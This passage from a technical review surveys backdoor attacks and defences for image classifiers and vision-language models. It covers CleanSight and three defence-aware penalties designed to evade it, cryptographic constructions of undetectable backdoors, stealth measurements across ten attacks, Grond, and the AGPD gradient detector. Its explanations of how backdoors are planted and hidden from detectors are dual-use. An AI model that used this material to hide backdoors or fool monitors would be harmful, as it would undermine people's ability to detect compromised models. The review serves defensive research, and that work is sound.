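Both amounts refer to the token from which the model predicts the next one. CleanSight compares the ratios with their averages μ and standard deviations σ on 200 benign examples:

score = √ Σ ((ratioᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²

Suppose there are only two heads, each with an average ratio of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A benign input with ratios of 0.6 and 0.4 scores √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4. A triggered input with ratios of 0.9 and 0.8 scores √(4² + 3²) = 5. CleanSight flags an input that scores higher than about 99% of the benign examples. It then finds every visual token that receives more than a small amount of attention from any head and blocks attention to those tokens in all later layers.

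Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight against six attacks on four datasets. Attack success rates were at least 92% without a defence and at most 4.7% with CleanSight. Answer quality on benign inputs usually changed little, but for one attack it fell from 66.5 to 53.3 points on a question-answering dataset. CleanSight also reduced the success rates of three attacks to 0% on four versions of a newer model, Qwen3-VL, with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

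WaNet was one of the six attacks. This kind of trigger barely changed the attention residual in Wang and colleagues' image classifier, but it failed against an attention-based defence in a vision-language model.

### Three attempts to evade CleanSight

Zhang and colleagues then considered a defence-aware attacker, who adds a penalty to the training loss to escape CleanSight. They tried three penalties:

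- The ratio penalty keeps the ratio of visual to text attention near its benign level.
- The score penalty moves CleanSight's score for triggered inputs into the benign range.
- The evenness penalty spreads attention evenly over the visual tokens, so that no token stands out for removal.

They combined each penalty with BadNets, Blend and SSBA (which they call ISSBA). The table shows the attack success rate before and after CleanSight, then the share of triggered inputs that CleanSight detected.

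| Penalty | BadNets | Blend | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 100% → 0%; 100% detected | 99.6% → 0%; 100% detected | 98.4% → 7.4%; 93% detected |
| Score | 88.4% → 0%; 95% detected | 98.8% → 0%; 100% detected | 52.7% → 4.2%; 92% detected |
| Evenness | 89.4% → 0%; 100% detected | 97.6% → 0%; 100% detected | 100% → 0%; 100% detected |

CleanSight wrongly flagged 0% to 8% of benign inputs. None of the nine attacks defeated it, which is stronger evidence that it works than tests against attackers who ignore the defence.

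The evenness penalty unsurprisingly failed to prevent detection, since CleanSight's ratio uses the total attention to the image, which stays the same however that attention is divided among the visual tokens.

Even if the penalty worked perfectly, it might not prevent removal either. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 visual tokens, and CleanSight by default removes a token when its attention weight exceeds 0.0001. If a head spread its attention evenly over the image, every token would exceed this threshold once the image received about 6% of the head's attention (576 × 0.0001 = 0.0576). CleanSight would then block the whole image, including the trigger.

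### Does hiding attention destroy the backdoor?

Zhang and colleagues argue from these results that backdoors in general have to redirect attention to the trigger, and that an attacker can't fully conceal this without destroying the backdoor. Their experiments support this claim but do not prove it.

Six of the nine attacks still succeeded more than 97% of the time before CleanSight intervened, so in those cases the penalties didn't destroy the backdoor. They didn't hide the attention either. If concealment does destroy the backdoor, the success rate before the defence should fall as attention becomes more normal. Zhang and colleagues don't report how close the penalties brought attention to its benign level, or what happens as a penalty becomes stronger, so we can't tell whether concealment is impossible or these penalties were too weak.

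The triggered inputs that CleanSight missed apparently had attention that looked normal to the detector and still activated the backdoor. With the score penalty on SSBA, it missed 8% of triggered inputs. If the backdoor worked on these as often as on triggered inputs in general, the attack success rate after the defence would be 0.08 × 52.7% = 4.2%, exactly the published figure. With the ratio penalty on SSBA, the same calculation gives 6.9%, close to the published 7.4%.

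The result for BadNets with the score penalty suggests the opposite. CleanSight missed 5% of triggered inputs, but none of the missed inputs produced the attacker's answer. The published figures don't show which inputs the detector missed, so these calculations can only suggest what happened.

The attacker in these tests also had limited control. Zhang and colleagues assume that the image encoder and the language model come from public releases, so a defender could notice any change to them. By default, the attacker trains only the adapter, which affects the visual tokens but not the weights the language model uses to compute its queries, keys and values. An attacker who publishes their own complete model could train every part. Zhang and colleagues did test ordinary backdoors that used LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights, and CleanSight reduced the backdoors'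 success rate to 5.1% or less. They report no defence-aware attack that used LoRA.

An attacker with full control can also give the trigger token a large value, because a token's influence depends on its value as well as its attention weight. In the three-token example, "tq" first had a weight of only 0.09. If its value is 20 and the other tokens have values of 1, "tq" contributes 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 to the average, and the other two together contribute 0.91. The trigger then dominates the result even though the attention weights in that layer look normal. The ordinary backdoors in Zhang and colleagues' tests evidently depended on attention, since evening it out disabled them, but this doesn't show that every backdoor does.

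All nine attacks used the same model and dataset and faced the same defence, so the results show only that CleanSight is hard to evade in this setting. An attacker might be able to hide attention from it with other penalties or more control over training.

### A signal in the activations

Even if an attacker kept the attention weights normal, the trigger's information would still have to reach the output through the activations. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for it there. They ran the same images through a backdoored model with and without the trigger and averaged the difference at each layer:

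direction = average of (activations with trigger − activations without trigger)

They then tested whether the backdoor depends on this direction. In 33 models with an attack success rate of at least 90%, they changed the weights so that no layer could write anything along it. For a layer with two outputs and a direction of (1, 0), this would turn an output of (5, 2) into (0, 2). In matrix form, the new weights are

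W_new = W − r rᵀ W

where W is a weight matrix and r is the direction, scaled to length 1.

This one change reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while benign accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The success rate fell below 5% for every attack, including WaNet, except Blend on CIFAR-100. Of the triggered images, 64.7% received their original label again.

Adding the direction to the activations of benign images had the opposite effect. When Karayalçin and colleagues added it to all tokens at one layer, the model gave 93.7% of the images the target label, even though they contained no trigger. When they added it only to the classification token, the model gave 67.6% of them that label.

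In the earliest layers, changing the classification token generally had no effect, because attention had not yet brought the trigger's information to that token from the image patches. The effect then increased sharply within two or three layers, and did so earlier for WaNet and other faint triggers spread over the image than for fixed-patch triggers. Attention carries the signal between tokens, but between attention steps the signal is in the activations.

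This doesn't give defenders a ready-made detector, because Karayalçin and colleagues needed the trigger to calculate the direction, and they state that real defenders can't assume they know it. The 33 models also don't include AIBA or any backdoor trained with a matching loss. Such a loss could reduce the average difference at the layers it covers.

Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any data. It checks whether the weights of the early layers align unusually well with the direction that the final layer uses to recognise one class. It easily found WaNet and BPP, which coarsens an image's colours. SSBA was often a borderline case, and the detector failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN's.

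Attention-based defences for vision transformers have roughly the opposite strengths. According to Karayalçin and colleagues, the two defences that Wang and colleagues tested against AIBA work well only on patch triggers. A defender could therefore detect more backdoors by inspecting both attention and weights, although Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker with full control of training could evade their weight-based detector fairly easily.

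## Must a working backdoor leave some internal difference?

Many of the backdoors described so far escaped one detector but left traces in another layer, in the weights or in the attention. Those results don't show whether a trace is unavoidable. A short argument shows that a backdoored network must process a triggered input differently from any clean network that classifies the input correctly. But cryptographers have proved that in some settings no practical method lets a defender observe this difference.

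### The same-input argument

Take a clean network and a backdoored one with the same architecture, and choose a layer through which all information must pass on its way to the output. For a triggered input x̃, let c(x̃) be the clean network's activations at that layer and a(x̃) the backdoored network's. Suppose for now that both networks have identical later layers, G. Then:

1. The clean network ignores the trigger, so G(c(x̃)) is the true class.
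2. If a(x̃) = c(x̃), then G(a(x̃)) = G(c(x̃)).
3. The backdoored network therefore also outputs the true class, and the backdoor fails.

A working backdoor must change either the activations at the matched layer or the layers after it. If only the later layers differ, the activations diverge in one of those layers, at the latest in the class scores. This argument requires a match across the whole layer. Venom matches only ten neurons, so the layer's other neurons can still differ.

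Suppose the chosen layer has two neurons, with activations (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a cat, and the later layers pick the class with the larger activation. The attacker wants the model to classify triggered dogs as cats. Same-input matching would give a triggered dog the activations (1, 0), so the model would still classify it as a dog. Cross-input matching gives it the clean model's cat activations, (0, 1), so the model classifies it as a cat.

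The triggered dog now has exactly the same activations as the benign cats, so neither clustering nor any other detector that looks only at this layer can separate them. But the clean model gives the triggered dog the activations (1, 0), which are √2 ≈ 1.41 away from the backdoored model's. Cross-input matching can remove the difference between two groups of inputs, but comparing the two networks on the same input still reveals a difference.

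The earlier layers must also turn dog-like activity into cat-like activity somewhere. If a triggered dog had the same activations as an ordinary dog at some earlier layer, all later layers would process the two identically. Some effect of the trigger must therefore be present at every layer before the matched one, although it can be small. Suppose the layers between an earlier layer and the matched one can enlarge a distance at most tenfold. If the same photograph with and without the trigger ends up 1.41 apart at the matched layer, the two versions must be at least 0.141 apart at the earlier layer. The activations of ordinary dogs may differ from each other by more than that, so a detector that compares groups could miss the gap. An attacker who wants a smaller gap needs layers that amplify more, and CLP checks the weights for signs of strong amplification.

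### What a defender would need

A defender with both a triggered input and a trustworthy clean model hardly needs to examine activations to detect the backdoor, because the two models already label that input differently. Comparing their activations then shows where inside the network the models diverge.

A defender who has a triggered input but no clean model can remove the trigger, if they know which part of the input it is, and compare the suspect network's internal responses to the two versions. Karayalçin and colleagues calculated their backdoor directions this way. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only compare the input with groups of benign inputs, and cross-input matching is designed to defeat that comparison.

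A defender who has a clean model but no triggered input can compare the two networks only on benign inputs, where the attacker wants them to match. Their weights may differ, but harmless fine-tuning would also make them differ.

The clean model must be comparable as well as trustworthy. A second clean network, trained from different random starting weights, might swap the first network's codes, using (0, 1) for dogs and (1, 0) for cats, with later layers adjusted to match. Its activations would differ from the first network's by 1.41 on every image, although neither network has a backdoor. A defender therefore needs a reference with the same starting weights, or a measure such as CKA that is unaffected by this kind of swap.

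### Observers who can only query the model

The strongest evidence that a defender may be unable to find a backdoor comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. How much they can prove depends on whether the observer can only query the model or can also see its weights.

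For an observer who can only query, they can put a backdoor into any model. Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The backdoored model treats each input as a text w, a desired output y and a possible signature σ:

output = the attacker's choice y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

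output = the original model's output, otherwise

In a loan application, for instance, the signature might occupy the least significant digits of a few numbers. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ.

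An observer who sees the weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but may notice that the network contains a signature check, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. The internal difference is also large, because the check fails on every input the defender can produce and succeeds on triggered ones. A single triggered input would therefore expose the check to anyone watching the activations.

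Fine-tuning doesn't remove this backdoor in typical versions of the construction. The check gives the same result on every fine-tuning input, so gradient descent gets no signal to change it. The proof doesn't cover pruning, and a component that stays idle on benign inputs seems easy to prune.

### Observers who see the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger kind of undetectability only for particular networks with one hidden layer. In the main example, each hidden neuron computes

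activation = cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input and g and b are random numbers that training never changes. Training adjusts only the weights that combine these activations into a score, whose sign determines the class.

The attacker trains the model honestly but tampers with the random numbers. They choose a secret vector k and draw each neuron's g so that g · k is very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to any input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose three hidden neurons have activations of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1 and equal weights of 1, so the score is 0.6. Adding the trigger k changes the activations to −0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 and the score to −0.6, which changes the class.

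The trigger reverses every hidden activation, yet an observer who has all the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell whether the network has a backdoor. The proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, or grids of points, are hard to solve, as newer encryption methods also do. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. That proof assumes it is hard to find a sparse pattern in random data.

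This is compatible with the same-input argument because the observer doesn't have the trigger. Anyone who saw an input before and after the attacker changed it could subtract one from the other to get k. They could then use k to check the weights, because in a backdoored network g · k would be close to half of an odd number for every neuron, which would almost never happen by chance.

These proofs don't cover ordinary deep networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they apply to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which gives the observer a clear standard for a clean model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectability to any training method, if honest training also ends by obfuscating the network, which means scrambling its description without changing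 its behaviour. This requires a cryptographic tool that is still impractical.

An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the holder of the cosine backdoor at manipulating inputs.

### A backdoor that is itself a match

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor for deep networks that is almost undetectable even to an observer with unlimited computing power. The construction requires the first layer to multiply the input by a fixed random matrix A that compresses n numbers into m. It also requires that the later layers neither shrink nor stretch distances too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers.

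To plant this backdoor, the attacker chooses a secret vector z, whose entries are all 1 or −1, and draws A so that A · z is almost zero. The inputs x and x + z then have nearly the same activations from the first layer onwards, so the backdoor gives them nearly the same output rather than sending them to a target class. For example, if one row of A is (0.7, 1.2, −1.9) and z is (1, 1, 1), the inputs (3, 5, 2) and (4, 6, 3) both give 4.3. When z has thousands of entries, finding such a vector from A alone is as hard as certain lattice problems.

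Here the backdoor is itself a match between activations, whereas an ordinary attack uses such a match to hide the backdoor. A detector that compares activations would find almost no difference between those for x + z and those for x.

Honestly drawn matrices also contain such vectors by chance, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker's advantage therefore comes mostly from knowing one, and the network itself is barely unusual. The statistical distance between backdoored and honest networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so there is less to detect when the first layer compresses more.

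### Removing what nobody can detect

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages a model's outputs over many copies of an input, each with random noise added. If the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes to the input, the average is nearly the same with and without the trigger. The method needs no assumptions about the suspect model, but the averaged outputs stay accurate only if the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can also use a larger trigger.

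Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan returned to this idea with two others in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), where the defender queries the suspect model to build a clean one. They show that for some data distributions, querying the model is barely more efficient than learning a clean one from scratch, so they focus on more regular problems, such as functions that are almost linear.

### Defenders who hold the triggered input

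Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender the full model and an input that may contain the trigger. What the defender lacks is the clean model. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, which here is one complete input.
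3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with the clean function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which it is.

Drawing the trigger at random helps the defender. If the attacker could choose the trigger, either function could pass as the original, and no defence would work. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which studies attackers who choose their inputs, also notes that a random trigger makes defence easier.

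With unlimited computing power, the defender can build a substitute for the missing clean model. They train many new functions, each on a random sample of inputs labeled with the suspect function's outputs, and take a vote of the new functions' outputs on the input in question. If the samples are small enough, most contain none of the altered inputs, so the vote tends to match the clean function's output. The defender rejects the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output.

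This works when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With d = 100 and ε = 0.000001, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs. Given enough votes, the defender's chance of error is then provably at most about 0.15%.

The general voting method takes too long to run in practice. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also prove that if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, there is no fast defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. In that case, the defender can run the triggered input and watch every intermediate value but still can't recognise the backdoor, although a single run would be enough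 if the defender had the clean function for comparison.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although a trained network may be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

### When every part looks normal

In some simple models, the internal activity reveals a backdoor even without a clean model for comparison. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, each extra test halves the share of inputs that reach a leaf. A change that affects very few inputs therefore requires a deep leaf in the clean tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the clean tree, so Christiano and colleagues can detect the backdoor by checking the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches.

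A similar check can fail for logical formulas. Consider a clean formula and a backdoored one with four inputs, each 0 or 1:

clean: x₃ and x₄

backdoored: (x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₃ and x₄)

They disagree only on (1, 1, 1, 0). In a version with 20 inputs, the first bracket joins 19 of them and is true for only one random input in 524,288, so a monitor could flag any input that makes it true. But Thomas Read found an equivalent form of the backdoored formula in which each logical operation receives every combination of values at least one time in eight. A monitor that checks each operation for rare combinations would find nothing unusual, even on the trigger.

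An attacker could in principle do the same with activations, so that every neuron has a common value and only the combination of values across layers reveals the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first rewrite the formula in a more revealing form. Nobody has a general way to do this for a large neural network.

### Triggers that a network learns from labels

The cryptographic constructions rely on tampering with random numbers or writing a secret directly into the model. Most practical attacks instead train the model on triggered inputs with the attacker's labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this training limits how well an attacker can protect the rule that determines which inputs are triggered.

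If a network can learn a backdoor's secret rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, poisoning can't install it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When recovering the secret was a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

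The theorem still holds when the attacker runs the training, as long as the training uses information about the rule only through the labels and the training inputs come from the same distribution as later ones. Many matching losses seem to meet the first condition, because they use the rule only to sort training inputs into triggered and benign. Such a loss might hide the trigger's effect on activations, but it couldn't make the rule harder for the defender to learn than it was for the attacker to install. The defender would still need examples of triggered inputs, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to get them.

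## Which internal differences remain when they are measured?

Proofs about undetectable backdoors concern what a defender could find in principle, so learning what trained backdoors leave behind in practice requires measurement. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026) compares ten attacks by how much the trigger changes the image, how far apart the activations of triggered and benign images lie, and how strongly single channels carry the backdoor. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could measure differences that a defender would have trouble finding.

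The main tests use 76 backdoored versions of ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. The attacks include the familiar BadNets, Blend, WaNet, BPP, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend. Narcissus adds an optimised pattern to images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. DFST uses a change of image style as its trigger. DFBA directly edits a trained network so that one channel per layer carries the backdoor, while Grond is designed to avoid such conspicuous channels.

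The ten attacks do not include Venom or the matching-loss attacks of Tan and Shokri, Xia and colleagues, or Doan and colleagues. Of the ten, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend have the most similar aim, but they work through the training labels instead of a matching loss.

### Five measures

Two of the study's measures describe the last hidden layer's activations. The silhouette score compares each sample's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the other group:

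silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The researchers first compress the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for mapping data that keeps close neighbours together but distorts longer distances. If triggered images lie 2 apart on average and 8 from the benign ones, their score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. If both distances are 4, their score is 0.

The other, the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance, is the measure with one line per class that Doan and colleagues devised for their attack.

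The other three measures concern channels. Trigger-activated change is the average distance between a channel's maps for the same image with and without the trigger. The channel Lipschitz bound is the limit on amplification that CLP uses. Either number can mislead by itself, because a channel may respond to the trigger without influencing the output, or influence the output without responding to the trigger. The researchers therefore propose a product of the two:

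Rⱼ = (trigger-activated change of channel j in the backdoored network) / (the same change in a benign network)

TUPⱼ = Rⱼ · (Lipschitz bound of channel j)

Suppose the trigger changes a channel's map by 6 in the backdoored network and by 2 in a benign network trained on the same data. The ratio is 3, so if the channel's bound is 1.5, the product is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Dividing by the benign network's change accounts for the effect a strong trigger has on activations in any network. The study mostly reports the average product over the channels of the last convolutional layer.

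The ratio pairs channels by their position in the layer, although two separately trained networks may use different channels for the same feature. In practice the average was fairly stable. When the researchers retrained four of the attacks and the benign networks with the same five random seeds, the product always ranked the attacks in the same order, but the Lipschitz bound alone did not.

### No attack is low in all three respects

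The table shows each attack's average position among the networks for the same dataset, from 0 for the smallest difference to 1 for the largest.

| Attack | Image | Activations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BPP | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
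| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BPP changes the image least but has one of the largest differences in the parameters. Adap-Patch has the smallest difference in the activations and a middling one in the parameters. Grond does best in the parameters, and its worst result, 0.42 for the image, is better than any other attack's worst. (Two of the study's four researchers also helped to develop Grond.)

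These positions give only the order of the attacks, and an average can hide disagreement between measures. On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the data poisoned, Adap-Patch's activations had a silhouette score of 0.050, compared with 0.355 for BadNets. Their Wasserstein distance was 1.91, between WaNet's 1.62 at a 2% poisoning rate and BadNets' 2.54. Adap-Patch therefore seems well hidden by silhouette score but unremarkable by Wasserstein distance.

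The t-SNE map may explain part of this. The researchers tested how the map affects a related score, which measures how much the benign target class overlaps with the triggered images from each original class. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of attacks by this score on the map correlated at only 0.52 with the ranking on the full 512-dimensional activations. A detector that uses all 512 dimensions might therefore still separate the two groups when the silhouette score on the map is low.

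The overlap score was introduced because triggered images don't always form one group. WaNet's triggered images formed subgroups by original class, which lowers the silhouette score even if no subgroup overlaps with the target class. The subgroups also fit Chen and colleagues' account, in which a triggered image keeps features of its original class.

Averaging over channels can also hide a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, DFBA had a maximum trigger-activated change of 413, while no other attack exceeded 14.3. But its average product was 10.2, lower than the 16.2 for BadNets at 5% poisoning. For example, if one of 512 channels has a value of 400 and the others are 1, the average is only 1.8.

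### When a small difference means a failed backdoor

Adap-Patch had the smallest Wasserstein distance of any attack on CIFAR-10, 0.765, when 5% of the data was poisoned, but its attack success rate was only 30.1%. The small distance may reflect the backdoor's failure, since a trigger that rarely changes the network's prediction probably changes its activations little too. At 0.3% poisoning, where the success rate was 92.2%, the distance was two and a half times as large.

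The result was more extreme on Tiny-ImageNet, where Adap-Patch at 0.3% poisoning had a distance of 0.084 and an attack success rate of 0.26%, so the model had practically no backdoor.

Only two of the eight Adap-Patch networks had attack success rates of at least 60%, and only one reached 80%. The researchers therefore trained the configuration that reached 80% 14 more times, with three different target classes. Across all 15 runs, the attack success rate was at least 71.5%, and the silhouette score ranged from 0.02 to 0.20. The lowest silhouette score among 28 networks with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or BPP backdoors was 0.37. The Wasserstein distances of the 15 Adap-Patch runs overlapped with those of the 28 other networks. Adap-Patch can evidently combine a working backdoor with a low silhouette score, but its unusually small Wasserstein distances seem to come from weak backdoors.

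When the researchers removed every network with an attack success rate below 60% or 80%, BPP still had the smallest differences in the image, Adap-Patch in the activations and Grond in the parameters. BPP and DFBA combined small image changes with success rates near 100%, but the networks with the smallest differences in activations or parameters had less reliable backdoors.

### Grond

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) introduces Grond. Xu and colleagues first tested 12 existing attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that each failed against at least one defence based on pruning or fine-tuning. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that corrects unusually large weights, was the most effective and reduced the success rate of all 12 attacks to below 25%. According to Xu and colleagues, these backdoors depend on a few channels that respond strongly to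 the trigger and stand out in the weights.

Grond's trigger is a faint pattern that already makes a clean network more likely to predict the target class, so the backdoored network has less to learn. After each pass through the training data, the attack finds the channels with unusually high Lipschitz bounds and replaces their weights with the layer's average. This step is much like the CLP defence, so the attacker is in effect training the network against that kind of defence. The next pass can restore the backdoor, but repeating the process many times spreads it across more channels.

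With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Grond's success rate was 98.0% before any defence, 87.9% after CLP and 80.1% after FT-SAM. Grond needed the repeated replacement of weights to withstand FT-SAM on another architecture, InceptionNeXt, where its success rate after the defence was 92.0% with this step and 2.4% without it.

Xu and colleagues also gave the defender the real trigger and pruned the channels that responded to it most. This removed the ten other attacks they tried and preserved benign accuracy, but with Grond it lowered benign accuracy. Venom is also designed to cause this drop.

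A defender who holds the training data may still find Grond's poisoned images. Confusion training trains a network on the poisoned dataset together with benign images with random labels. The random labels disrupt the link between an image's content and its label, so images the network still classifies as labelled are suspect. At 5% poisoning, this method found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the benign ones. At 1% poisoning, it found only 208 of 500 and wrongly flagged 13.5%.

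Xu and colleagues expected a faint trigger and inconspicuous parameters to produce similar activations. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, their activation maps show triggered images mixed with the target class. At 5% poisoning, however, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* reports a silhouette score of 0.435 for Grond on CIFAR-10, not far below 0.473 for plain Blend. The similarity in activations seems to depend on how much data the attacker poisons.

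Grond's parameters also differ from a clean network's, but in the opposite direction from most backdoors, because its highest Lipschitz bound is usually lower. On CIFAR-10 the highest bound was 3.60 in Grond's network and 6.09 in the benign one. Grond's was also lower on CIFAR-100 (3.78 against 4.92) and Imagenette (3.14 against 5.31), though not on Tiny-ImageNet. The study treats zero as the ideal value, so it counts these low bounds as a success for the attacker. But they also mean the network is unusually insensitive, and a defender could look for that.

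Whether such a check would work is uncertain. The results table lists one benign value per dataset, and the bound typically varied by about 17% between training runs of the same attack. Benign training methods that limit a network's sensitivity might also produce low values.

### Do the measures agree?

The researchers calculated rank correlations between the measures across the 76 networks to test whether one measure could replace another. A correlation of 1 means two measures rank the networks in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. They computed the intervals by resampling whole attacks, because networks with the same attack are not independent.

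| Measures compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image with image | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Activations with activations | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameters with parameters | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Image with activations | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Image with parameters | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Activations with parameters | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

Measures of the same kind agree better than measures of different kinds. The average gap in agreement is 0.50, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.62, and it is just as large for the networks with success rates of at least 60%. The study's title suggests that a faint trigger tends to leave a larger difference inside the network, but the evidence for this stronger claim is weaker because the interval for image and parameters includes zero.

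One such correlation is clearly negative, with an interval of −0.80 to −0.47. The product of trigger response and channel influence tends to fall as the total change to the pixels grows. The formula may account for part of this, because it divides a channel's change in the backdoored network by its change in a benign one. If a faint trigger and a strong trigger both change a channel's map by 8 in their backdoored networks, but by 1 and 4 respectively in a benign network, the ratios are 8 and 2. The strong trigger gets the lower result although both backdoored networks respond equally.

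The last row of the table is the most relevant to attacks that match activations. Networks with small differences in activations tend to have small differences in parameters, but the relation is loose, and it falls to 0.29 when the weakest backdoors are excluded. An attacker who matches a clean model's activations therefore can't assume that the parameters also look normal.

The results also vary with the architecture. The ranking of attacks by their activations was similar on ResNet18 and VGG16, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but the correlation between ResNet18 and a small vision transformer was only 0.35. Some attacks hardly worked on the transformer, where WaNet succeeded in 22% of attempts and BPP in 3%. The transformer's parameters were not measured, because both underlying measures are defined for convolutional channels.

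### From measurements to defences

A measured difference helps a defender only if some defence can use it. The researchers tested ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette and compared the outcomes with their measurements, adjusting for the dataset and for how well each backdoor worked before the defence was applied. Smaller changes to the image were associated mainly with evading defences that examine inputs, smaller differences in activations with evading detectors that examine activations, and smaller differences in parameters with surviving pruning and repair. No measure predicted the outcome for all ten defences.

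A defender cannot compute most of these measurements. The Lipschitz bound needs only the network's weights, but the silhouette score needs the poisoned training samples, and the Wasserstein distance and trigger-activated change need the trigger. The product needs a benign network as well. A large difference on these measures therefore shows that a backdoor left a trace, but a practical detector has to find that trace with less information.

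### Reading gradients instead of activations

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, responded to attacks such as Adap-Blend with a detector called AGPD, which examines gradients. A gradient here describes how much the score of a sample's label would change if a channel's activation changed slightly:

gradient of channel c = average over positions of ∂(score of the label)/∂(activation of c)

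Yuan and colleagues start from the observation that a backdoored network tends to give triggered images activations similar to those of benign images from the target class. Because the two kinds of image are very different, they expect the network to move them toward these similar activations in different directions, and they use the gradient to indicate the direction.

Gradients can differ even when activations nearly agree. For example, suppose the score is max(0, h₁ − 1) + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two channels. A benign image with activations (1.1, 0.9) has the gradient (1, 1). A triggered image with activations (0.9, 1.1) has the gradient (0, 1), because its first activation is below the threshold of 1. The activation vectors are about 11 degrees apart, and the gradients are 45 degrees apart.

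AGPD first trains a network on the suspect data and computes the gradient of every sample. For each class, it measures how widely the gradient directions spread, starting from the gradient of one clean sample. The class with an unusually wide spread is the suspected target class. AGPD repeats this for many layers and uses the layer where a class stands out most.

Within the suspected class, it gives each sample a closeness score:

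closeness = (1 − cos θ_far) / ((1 − cos θ_far) + (1 − cos θ_clean))

where θ_clean is the angle between the sample's gradient and that of the clean sample, and θ_far is the angle to the gradient farthest from the clean one. A benign sample with cosines of 0.9 to the clean gradient and 0.2 to the farthest scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89. A poisoned sample with cosines of 0.2 and 0.99 scores 0.01/(0.01 + 0.8) = 0.01. AGPD removes samples that score below 0.05 and repeats the calculation on the rest.

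Yuan and colleagues tested ten attacks, including Adap-Blend, and report that gradients distinguished poisoned from benign samples better than activations did, and that their detector, AGPD, outperformed the existing detectors. They used ten clean images per class. In their main tests, they poisoned 10% of the data for attacks that change labels, whereas the Venom paper used only 0.3% for Adap-Blend. Detection at the higher rate is weak evidence that AGPD would catch an attacker who poisons so few images.

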